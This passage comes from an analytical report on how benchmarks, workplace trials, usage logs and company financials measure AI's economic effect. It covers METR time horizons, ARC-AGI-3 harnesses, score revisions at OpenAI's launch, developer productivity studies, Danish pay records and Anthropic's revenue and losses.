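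To find that point, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, but its set has too few that are long enough to be hard for the strongest systems. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that it can't reliably measure anything higher with its current tasks. Two models could therefore both score above 16 hours even if they differ greatly in ability.

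Longer tasks would fix this for software, but not for all paid work. The method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, but the Center for AI Safety found that this wasn't true of its freelance projects.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the choice of harness

Brockman relied heavily on ARC-AGI-3 for his claim about the AGI era, but it contains no paid work. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions and require no language or outside knowledge. A system has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. A player's moves are compared with a human baseline, so wasted moves lower the score. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored only 48% on the public ones.

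Astra has two very different scores on this test, each from a different *harness*, the software around a model that controls its tools, memory and number of attempts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (approximate cost) | Provider Adapter harness (approximate cost) |
|---|---|---|
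| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter keeps Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the history when it gets too long. This memory made more difference than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and no extended reasoning, 34 points above its best result without the adapter.

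OpenAI had argued for such a harness before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ARC Prize's harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex use both settings, and neither setting contains any advice about the games.

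ARC Prize also has good reasons for its common harness. It wants to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the people who built the software around it, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a hand-built harness on a game the harness's makers knew, but the same approach scored 0% on an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes.

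An accounting firm that subscribes to ChatGPT gets memory features that keep the model's reasoning between clicks, so the Provider Adapter is the fairer test for its purposes. The Standard harness is better for comparing models. OpenAI's launch table mixes the two, listing Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter beside Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. As TNW points out, the like-for-like increase is from 7.8% to 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still very large.

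Other companies' models can also score higher with a different harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an open-source kit for building AI agents raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. The kit's developers were promoting their own product, so the figure needs independent confirmation. If it holds up, a score near 100% doesn't set Astra apart from Claude Opus 5, which was not greeted as the start of an era.

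ARC Prize doesn't regard either of Astra's scores as proof of AGI. It calls Astra a "step-function change" in ability, but points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is open-ended. Tax law also has rules, but a client may bring a tax adviser half the paperwork and a vague worry about an overseas account, without a definite goal.

### Scores that moved after the launch

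Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch page and found changes well beyond the hallucination rate. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI cut the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 from 87.8% to 78%, then raised it to 83%. Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, so its lead briefly looked much larger. Other edits went in the opposite direction, raising Sol's score on an internal cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5% and two Anthropic scores on a healthcare test. OpenAI later restored Sol's original 5.5% and Fable's original 87.8%.

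OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points between runs and that its edits were fixes meant to best estimate how the available models perform. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised, since the model version, the harness and the grading often change in the last days before a launch. He would like companies to say what they changed whenever they revise a score.

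Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford University, suspect "benchmaxxing", the practice of repeating a test under different conditions to get the highest score. This inflates results even without cheating. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, its average score is 50%, but the best of six runs will average about 56%.

In a mild example of this, OpenAI changed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score from 98.6% in a draft sent to journalists to 99.9% in the published table. ARC Prize obtained the first score at maximum reasoning effort and the second at high effort. OpenAI discloses in a note that each figure is the highest at any effort, so this isn't deception. But ARC Prize uses a single run for each result, and a 1.3-point difference between single runs could easily be luck. A customer would also have to choose a reasoning level before seeing which one worked best.

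None of the reported changes affected AutomationBench, Agents' Last Exam or OSWorld. Missing detail is the more serious problem for an outsider. Reuel and Hardy note that OpenAI's technical report on Astra omits even the number of items in its hallucination test.

### From tasks to jobs

A high score on separate tasks can turn into a low success rate on a whole job. Consider a job of ten tasks, each of which depends on the one before, and a system that does each task correctly 90% of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance that it completes the job without any error is:

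**0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.35, or 35%**

Checking makes a large difference. If a reviewer looks at each task before the next begins and corrects half of the errors, each task ends up right 95% of the time instead of 90%.

| Errors caught and corrected | Each task right in the end | Whole job without error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 35% |
| Half | 95% | 60% |
| 80% | 98% | 82% |
| 95% | 99.5% | 95% |

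People make mistakes too. Someone who gets each task right 97% of the time completes a ten-task job without error only 74% of the time. A system with a good reviewer could therefore be more reliable than a person working unchecked.

Whether using AI with human review also saves money depends on how long the checking takes. A job of ten one-hour tasks takes a person ten hours. Suppose the AI makes an average of one error per job, and a reviewer spends 15 minutes checking each task, catches 80% of the errors, and takes an hour to correct each one caught. Checking then takes 2.5 hours and corrections take 0.8 hours on average, for a total of 3.3 hours. If each check takes 45 minutes, the total is 8.3 hours and most of the gain disappears. Leaving all the checking to the end can be worse, because an error in the second task may mean redoing the eight that followed it.

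A second AI system could check the work more cheaply. The Center for AI Safety found that its critic agent improved the freelance work, but its AI judge failed, which suggests that such reviewers can miss what a client would notice. Even a critic that caught only 30% of errors would raise the success rate from 35% to 48%.

The 35% figure also assumes that errors are independent. If they all fell in the same tenth of jobs, such as those with illegible paperwork, 90% of jobs would come out right. The simple calculation also implies that longer work should fail more often, which the freelance projects give some reason to doubt. Agents can repair some of their own mistakes along the way, and differences between kinds of work may hide the effect of length. A firm would therefore need to test whole jobs rather than multiply scores from separate tasks.

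### Work outside the samples

A good result on GDPval or the Remote Labor Index shows that a system can produce work of a certain standard on a defined sample of tasks when given complete instructions. The samples are narrower than their names suggest. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work and leaves out tutoring, customer service and other work that involves dealing with clients. A score of 41.3% on the index therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote work.

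Employees know much that is never written in a task brief. An accountant may remember that one client always forgets a rental property and that another wants bad news by telephone. The third test in Brand and Burnham's comparison, APEX-Agents, is a little closer to office work because the relevant documents are mixed in with duplicates and other clients' files. Its tasks come from banking, consulting and law and take an expert only about two hours, yet the top score in February was 30%, against 74% on GDPval. The clutter may be only part of the reason, since the test's makers also revised the tasks to make them harder. The system still gets one prompt and submits one result, without asking the client questions or hearing objections.

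The tests also don't measure what happens after the work is delivered. A freelancer whose work turns out to be wrong has to redo it or lose the client, and an accountant who signs a false return may face a penalty. A firm that uses AI still needs someone to take that responsibility, and a careful person won't do so without checking the work. The Remote Labor Index uses paid, trained evaluators to find unacceptable work, which is still 59% of the total for the best model. Its scores don't include the cost of this checking, which a client would have to pay.

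Brand and Burnham expect that AI systems with near-perfect scores would not replace professionals, who would instead spend more of their day planning, delegating and checking. Adoption would also depend on other things, such as whether the firm trusts the system with client data. Upwork's clients could keep hiring people for work that AI does acceptably, and this would not change the Remote Labor Index.

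## Workplace trials and firm records

Other researchers measure output in workplaces, using either randomised trials or firms' own records. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign who may use AI, or on which tasks. Firms' records cover many more people for much longer, but workers usually choose when to start using AI, and the most eager may already have been the most productive. Most evidence of both kinds comes from software, where developers adopted AI early and almost every step of the work is timestamped.

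### METR's trials with software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

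The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and outside experts in economics and machine learning predicted a cut of nearly 40%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but after the trial the developers believed AI had cut their time by 20%. The 19% estimate is imprecise because the trial had so few developers. Its confidence interval (the range of values reasonably consistent with the data) runs from 2% to 39% longer.

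The setting probably explains part of the slowdown. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards. The developers also knew the projects so well that an assistant had less to add. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. They warn against concluding that AI is useless in other work, or that later models would fail to speed up the same developers.

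In August 2025 METR began a new trial with newer AI tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect.

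METR doesn't trust these estimates, because the study often missed the developers and tasks that AI would probably have helped most. More developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

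Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts eight of them to nine hours each and the other two to one hour each, saving 26 of the 100 hours, or 26%. If the developer keeps the last two tasks out of the trial, the researchers see a saving of 8 hours out of 80, or 10%. METR therefore thinks its figures understate the true speed-up, but it considers the data only very weak evidence of how large the speed-up is. It could assign fixed tasks in future, which would stop developers from choosing what to submit but would make the work less realistic.

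Trials like these also go out of date quickly. METR published its first result in July 2025 and was testing newer tools the next month. Many of the best-known trials are older. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes that the main studies of customer support, professional writing and consulting tested chatbots and similar assistants, not agents that carry out a task from start to finish. The results of those studies, encouraging or not, are poor evidence about a system like Astra.

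### Trials outside software

Customer service suits trials because firms can time each chat and customers can rate it. In one of those earlier studies, AI raised support agents' productivity by 14% to 15% on average, and by 34% for novices. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports less favorable results from a newer experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, which randomly gave some of its service agents an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant identified problems sooner, finished chats faster and got better ratings. But their customers were no less likely to have to contact support again, which the study used as its objective measure of whether an agent had solved the problem.

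The average also obscures a loss among the best agents. With the assistant, they got lower ratings and solved fewer problems, apparently not because they relied on it too much, while the weakest agents gained most. A manager who looked only at chat length would conclude that everyone should have the assistant.

In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand (2026) found similarly uneven gains in a different kind of work. Participants standing in for early-career office workers taught themselves a technical subject, and those who used a language model did better on average than those who used traditional resources. Skill in questioning the model and checking its answers predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. Studying is only part of most jobs, so the result is better evidence of who benefits from AI than of what a firm would gain.

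### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company would measure progress in merged *pull requests* per engineer. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes, which colleagues normally review before merging them into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers used Cursor at first and then mostly Claude Code, with models as recent as Claude Opus 4.6.

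By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. AI caused only part of that increase. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues compared the change in developers' output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same, which removes the effect of anything that affected the whole company at once. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

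The researchers are more confident about the direction of the effect than its size. A simpler measure, the average change after a developer adopts AI, ranges from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, and the lowest estimates are not clearly distinguishable from zero. The researchers think the methods behind those low estimates understate a gain that grows with experience.

The records give little sign that developers split single changes into several to meet the public target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and output rose when each developer began using AI rather than when the company announced the target. Developers worked on slightly more days, but that accounts for at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure how much the extra code was worth to customers.

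Pull requests more than tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that reverse an earlier change fell slightly. These figures are reassuring about sudden breakdowns but are weaker evidence of quality, because a company that checks less strictly will merge more, and code that is hard to maintain may cause no trouble for years. Light checking also occurs outside this company. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests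 that AI agents submitted to popular open-source projects, though a maintainer can read code without leaving a comment.

Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. If AI increased pull requests 1.46-fold, the preferred estimate, a developer who submitted 44 would have managed about 30 without it, so the extra 14 cost roughly $60 each. That is low compared with an engineer's salary, but it excludes the cost of reviewers' time.

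Microsoft's records point to a smaller gain over a shorter period. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of the company's engineers between January and April 2026, when it was introducing Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Engineers who adopted either agent merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. AI help had been available in their code editors for several years, so the 24% is in addition to any gain from those older tools.

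### From code written to software used

Pull requests are only an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the gain beyond this stage, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They studied three generations of tools between 2022 and 2026: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Because many apparent non-users may use AI privately, they compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

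| Stage of the work | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 times |

The 2.8-fold increase in commits is the 180% rise in coding activity that often appears in headlines. The gain falls to 30% by the time software is ready for users.

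The largest drop is the first, between lines of code and files. Becker and colleagues note that AI often writes longer code that does the same thing, so some of this drop may not be a loss. The later drop, from 2.5 times as many pull requests to 1.3 times as many releases, matters more to a business. Demirer and colleagues attribute it to the work people still have to do to review the code and prepare the release. But a release can contain more than it used to, so counting releases may understate what developers deliver.

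Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows, while Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 for the whole economy. In the earlier two-task example, lowering the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.25 would reduce the maximum output from double to about 1.26 times its starting level. The 0.25 estimate is for software made with the tools of 2022 to 2026, and it could rise if AI also took over reviewing and releasing. According to MIT Sloan's account of the study, the researchers expect better AI to relieve these bottlenecks.

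The gain shrinks again when software reaches the public. Demirer and colleagues tracked new applications in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store, but their total use in the first three months after release, measured by ratings or downloads, has not risen in any of the four. A growing share don't attract even a modest number of users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them, and the data are consistent with either explanation.

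Most companies' internal software never appears in an app store, and neither do many of the products that businesses sell to one another. The company that He and colleagues studied sells software to other businesses, so its gains would not show up in these marketplaces. He and colleagues also didn't measure how much customers used the software, so it is unclear whether doubling pull requests gave customers anything they wanted.

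### Pay and hours in Denmark

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses Danish tax records to look for effects on workers themselves. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to monthly records of pay, hours and occupation. The workers came from 11 occupations in which chatbots should be especially useful, including accountants, software developers, teachers and office clerks. They compared workers who used chatbots with similar workers who did not, before and after ChatGPT's launch.

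Two years after the launch, chatbot use had made no measurable difference to earnings or recorded hours, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. This also held for daily users and for those who reported large benefits. Employment of young workers in these occupations fell, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. The first version of the study, which FlowingData (2025) summarised, reached the same conclusion with a tighter bound of 1%.

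AI can save time even when a study finds no effect on pay. Users in the Danish study reported saving an average of 2.8% of their time, or about 13 minutes in an eight-hour day, according to *Everybody's using AI. So why isn't productivity budging?* (Fisher, 2025). If employers had passed all of that on in higher pay, the study would probably have detected it, but it could not have ruled out a rise half that size. 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, which leaves recorded hours unchanged.

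At workplaces that actively promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use. Chatbot users were also more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings. There were too few of them to raise the average. People who take up chatbots may also be more likely to look for better jobs. The records stop in December 2024, before coding agents came into wide use, so the study doesn't measure how newer systems have affected pay.

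### Why workers' estimates are weak evidence

A worker does each task only once, with or without AI, and has to guess how long it would have taken the other way. The developers in METR's study were off by 39 percentage points, even though they had recorded their time on every task. METR knows of no other study that collected both opinions and experimental results from the same people, so nobody knows whether workers in general are that far off.

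Even an accurate estimate of how much AI speeds up work can overstate how much value it adds. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed but 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording of the question. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in a morning instead of three days. The researcher may truthfully report a sixfold speed-up, but without AI they would never have built the dashboard, and the project would hardly have suffered.

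METR's own staff, who know about the earlier mistake, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could inspect the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, which may have biased the sample toward those with strong feelings about AI.

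### Unchanged workflows and early adopters

A short trial can also miss gains that come from reorganising work around AI. Developers in METR's trials had little chance to do this because permission to use AI changed from one task to the next. An accounting firm that lent one employee a chatbot for a month would also miss these gains, because a month is too short to reorganise the office.

He and colleagues' records support the view that adding AI is not enough unless people also change how they work. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer first used AI, but in their month-by-month analysis it had roughly doubled after nine months. By then the company had rebuilt its review process and some managers had gone back to writing code. In its survey of earlier research on firms, *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) reaches the same conclusion, but adds that firms which do reorganise often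 struggle to sustain the gains. A claim that benefits will follow reorganisation therefore needs its own evidence, because otherwise it could be used to excuse any disappointing result.

Results from enthusiastic firms may instead overstate AI's effect. The company that He and colleagues studied paid for AI tools without limits and had many new projects. AI raised output by 44% in code started since 2022, but by a statistically uncertain 12% in older code. A bank whose systems date from the 1990s might expect a gain closer to 12%. Early adopters at the company were also far more productive than their colleagues before they used AI. Comparing them with their own past accounts for that difference, but not for the possibility that they learn new tools faster. He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

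Software is a favourable case because a developer can often run a program and see at once whether it works, while a mistake in a tax return may not surface until an audit. Even among programmers, the average gain may be much smaller than the gain among those who use AI. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code in 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. They estimate that in the United States AI writes 29% of new functions (short, self-contained pieces of code) in the programming language Python, and that this has raised the quarterly volume of code contributions by 3.6%.

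## Use, adoption and revenue

Workplace studies measure what AI does for people who use it, and most of the people studied have been programmers. The effect on a whole economy also depends on how many people use AI and for how much of their work. AI companies keep logs of that use, and government statisticians survey firms about it. Outsiders have also been able to see what Anthropic's customers pay since the company published the prospectus for its share sale in October 2026.

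### What people use Claude for

In its Economic Index, a series of reports that started in 2025, Anthropic samples conversations with Claude and sorts them by task. It has Claude answer the same questions about each conversation: how complex the task is, what skill it takes, whether it is for work, study or personal life, how much Claude decides on its own and whether it succeeds. Anthropic also matches tasks to the occupations they usually belong to, so a plumber's request for help with his own tax return may count as an accountant's task.

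Coding was the largest use of the Claude.ai website in February 2026, at 35% of conversations, according to The Decoder (2026). The ten most common tasks made up 19% of traffic, down from 24% three months earlier, so use was spreading across more tasks. In its June edition, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what they produced. Explanations were the most common, at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15%. Code and technical work made up about a sixth. Around 35% of conversations were personal on weekdays and nearly half at weekends. Questions about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

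The tax figures are good evidence that people rely on Claude for obligations with real consequences. They can't show whether the returns were right.

### Automation and assistance

Anthropic counts a conversation as *automation* if the user hands over a task with little or no further input ("translate this document") or only sends the result back for changes. It calls the rest *augmentation*, where the user and Claude work on the task together. In September 2025, Anthropic found that 77% of business use through its API, which connects a company's own software to Claude, was automation, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai.

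By February 2026 there was no clear sign of a shift towards automation. PPC Land reports that augmentation made up 53% of Claude.ai conversations that month, one percentage point more than in November. Automation fell sharply in the API data, but PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how Anthropic classified workflows.

The June edition has better evidence on delegation because it compares the same kind of work in different products. When people produce a blog post or article in Anthropic's chat products, the median conversation takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, which Anthropic built for longer independent work, the median is one human prompt. On a five-point scale of autonomy, Claude Code sessions score 0.37 points higher on average, and about two thirds of that difference comes from people delegating more of the same tasks. Some of the gap remains when both products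 run the same model. People may therefore delegate more because a new product makes it convenient, even if the model is no more capable.

Automation in this sense describes how someone uses Claude in a conversation, not how much of their job they hand over to it. If an accountant sends Claude a client's papers in one message, the conversation counts as automation, even if she then spends an hour checking the return. If she instead exchanges ten messages with Claude and signs the return unread, it counts as augmentation, although she has left more of the responsibility to the system.

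OpenAI's users look quite different. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 70% of messages from consumer accounts had nothing to do with work, up from 53% a year earlier. Only about 4% concerned programming. Users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages, asked for a finished output in 40% and expressed something in 11%. Requests for a finished output are the closest to Anthropic's automation, but they would also include a request for a draft that the user then spends an afternoon improving with ChatGPT. The study excludes business accounts and is over a year old, so it doesn't cover how companies now use OpenAI's agents.

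### What the logs leave out

Each company's logs cover only some of its own customers. The API data in the Economic Index include only traffic that goes directly through Anthropic. Many businesses buy Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon, and Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) puts such sales at half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. The Index may therefore miss much of the business use that matters most to the economy.

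The logs also cover only the conversation, so Anthropic can't see whether a client accepted a report, how long somebody spent correcting it, or whether anyone would have written it without AI. It tried to fill part of this gap by linking survey answers to the usage records of about 9,700 people. Of these, 86% reported working faster and 69% reported better work. But all of them were regular Claude users, and about 30% worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees. Workers' own estimates of their gains are also unreliable, as METR's trial showed.

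Outsiders can analyse the summary tables that Anthropic publishes, but they can't draw a new sample of conversations or check the results by having a person or a rival's model classify the same ones. This matters most for the success measure, because a Claude model is rating Claude's own work. Privacy is a good reason not to release the conversations, but it means readers have to rely on the company's classifier.

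### Any use and intensive use

The US Census Bureau surveys firms of all sizes every two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services, and roughly a tenth said yes. It then broadened the question to cover any business function, and the share jumped to about 18% within weeks. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a bakery that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements would probably have answered no before the change and yes after it. On the new question, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August 2026.

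The increase is real, but it started from a low base. Korinek and colleagues estimated that people did only about 1.4% of US work with AI in mid-2026. That share is much smaller than the fifth of firms that use AI, because most users apply it to only a few tasks.

Large firms have gone further. In *The State of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of companies with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of respondents reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. The benefits may still be to come, since reorganisation takes time. Competition may also have forced firms to pass savings on to customers, so that AI had an economic effect without raising profits. Or the agents may not be saving much. The survey results don't show which of these explanations apply, and they rely on managers' judgement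 of what earnings would have been without AI.

Anthropic's customer figures have a similar weakness. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the 12 months to September 2026. For a company with 20,000 employees, that is $5 per employee per year. The number of very large customers is more informative: more than 1,900 customers spent at least $1 million over the same period, and around 250 spent at least $10 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

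### Anthropic's use of its own system

AI developers are probably the most intensive users of AI, but their internal use brings in no revenue. In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its own AI research and development Claude does. It reported that Claude "leads" 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. At this level, which Anthropic calls AL4, people still supervise the work. Anthropic discloses that its own models made the ratings, so the size of the reported increase depends on how accurately Claude rates its own contribution and on whether newer models give higher ratings for the same work.

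If the ratings are right, Claude leads 26% of the work, but the resulting speedup depends on how long each part takes. Suppose the share refers to the time people would have needed, Claude's part now takes no time, and the other 74% takes as long as before. Research would then be about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). Claude also helps with the rest, which could raise the figure, while supervision lowers it.

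In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic, used staff records to show how much time supervising AI agents can take. By August, agents working interactively with staff logged six hours for every hour that employees worked, and human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so staff now build tools to monitor the agents instead. The paper also reports that output rose as individual employees adopted new tools, and that junior posts make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring than before.

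The average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to the company's prospectus, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). This figure deserves little weight as a measure of economic output, because in Demirer and colleagues' study a huge increase in code came with only a modest increase in releases.

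### Run rate and revenue earned

Revenue is what a company earned from its customers over a stated period. A *run rate* scales revenue from a short recent period up to a full year. In its prospectus, Anthropic multiplies usage fees from the past 28 days by 13 and adds monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12, as National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) explains.

This method can overstate or understate a year's revenue. Suppose a company sells tax software by the return and earns $1.5 million in the 28 days before the filing deadline, but only $100,000 in each of the year's other twelve 28-day periods. Its run rate in mid-April is $19.5 million, while its revenue for the year is $2.7 million. In December its run rate is $1.3 million, less than half of that revenue. For a company that grows steadily, a run rate fairly describes its current size, but it is still not the amount the company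 earned in a year.

Anthropic earned $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, more than three times its revenue for the whole of 2025, which TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* (2026) puts at $4.59 billion. Its run rate at the end of July was $65 billion, according to Hindustan Times (2026), and other reports put it higher. That is about twice the $32.6 billion obtained by doubling the half-year's revenue, because revenue grew from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.56 billion in the second. The July run rate was a fair guide to the months that followed, as third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, a pace of $68 billion a year. But it was far higher than Anthropic's actual revenue over the 12 months to the end of September, which was about $35 billion.

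Anthropic's revenue rose almost 2.5-fold between the first and second quarters, but only 47% between the second and third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is nearing saturation, though one slower quarter isn't enough to settle that.

OpenAI's figures show how much reported revenue depends on accounting. In late September, reports based on what OpenAI had told investors put its run rate near $70 billion. In October, the reported figure for September fell to almost $50 billion. Reuters attributes the gap mainly to an attempt to make the higher number comparable with Anthropic's. Anthropic includes sales through cloud partners, which keep about 16% of each dollar, while OpenAI normally excludes such sales. The higher figure counted gross revenue from partnerships, according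 to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026). OpenAI has told investors that it expects to reach $70 billion on its usual measure by the end of 2026, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

US GDP is about $30 trillion a year, which gives a sense of scale.

| Measure | Reported | At a yearly rate | Relative to US GDP |
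|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, revenue in 2025 | $4.59 billion | $4.59 billion | 0.02% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $32.6 billion | 0.11% |
| Anthropic, run rate at the end of July 2026 | $65 billion | $65 billion | 0.22% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $67.8 billion | 0.23% |
| OpenAI, second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | $26.8 billion | 0.09% |
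| OpenAI, run rate in September 2026 | Almost $50 billion | Almost $50 billion | 0.17% |

These percentages aren't the companies' contributions to US GDP. Both companies sell worldwide, and much of what they sell goes to other businesses. GDP counts those purchases only through the price of what the businesses then sell.

### The $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic's net loss in the first half of 2026 was about five times its revenue, but very little of it was money spent on running the business. Roughly $72.4 billion came from revaluing convertible notes and similar agreements. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. If an investor lends $100 million for a note convertible into 10 million shares, and the share price rises from $10 to $30, the note is worth about $300 million. The company must record a $200 million loss, although it has paid out no cash. Its existing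 owners still bear a cost because they give up shares worth $300 million for $100 million.

The loss was so large because Anthropic had become more valuable. The operating loss, which excludes these revaluations, was $693 million for the half-year, down from $2.1 billion a year earlier. Anthropic made a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter, then a $567 million operating loss in the third.

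Anthropic's cash position supports this reading. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, cites figures from the prospectus showing that by the end of June the company had raised $141.1 billion over its lifetime and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments.

The larger financial risk is Anthropic's commitment to spend $895.4 billion, almost all of it on computing. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter pace. Commitments this large are strong evidence that Anthropic's managers expect far more demand, but no evidence that the demand will come.

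### Revenue as a measure of value

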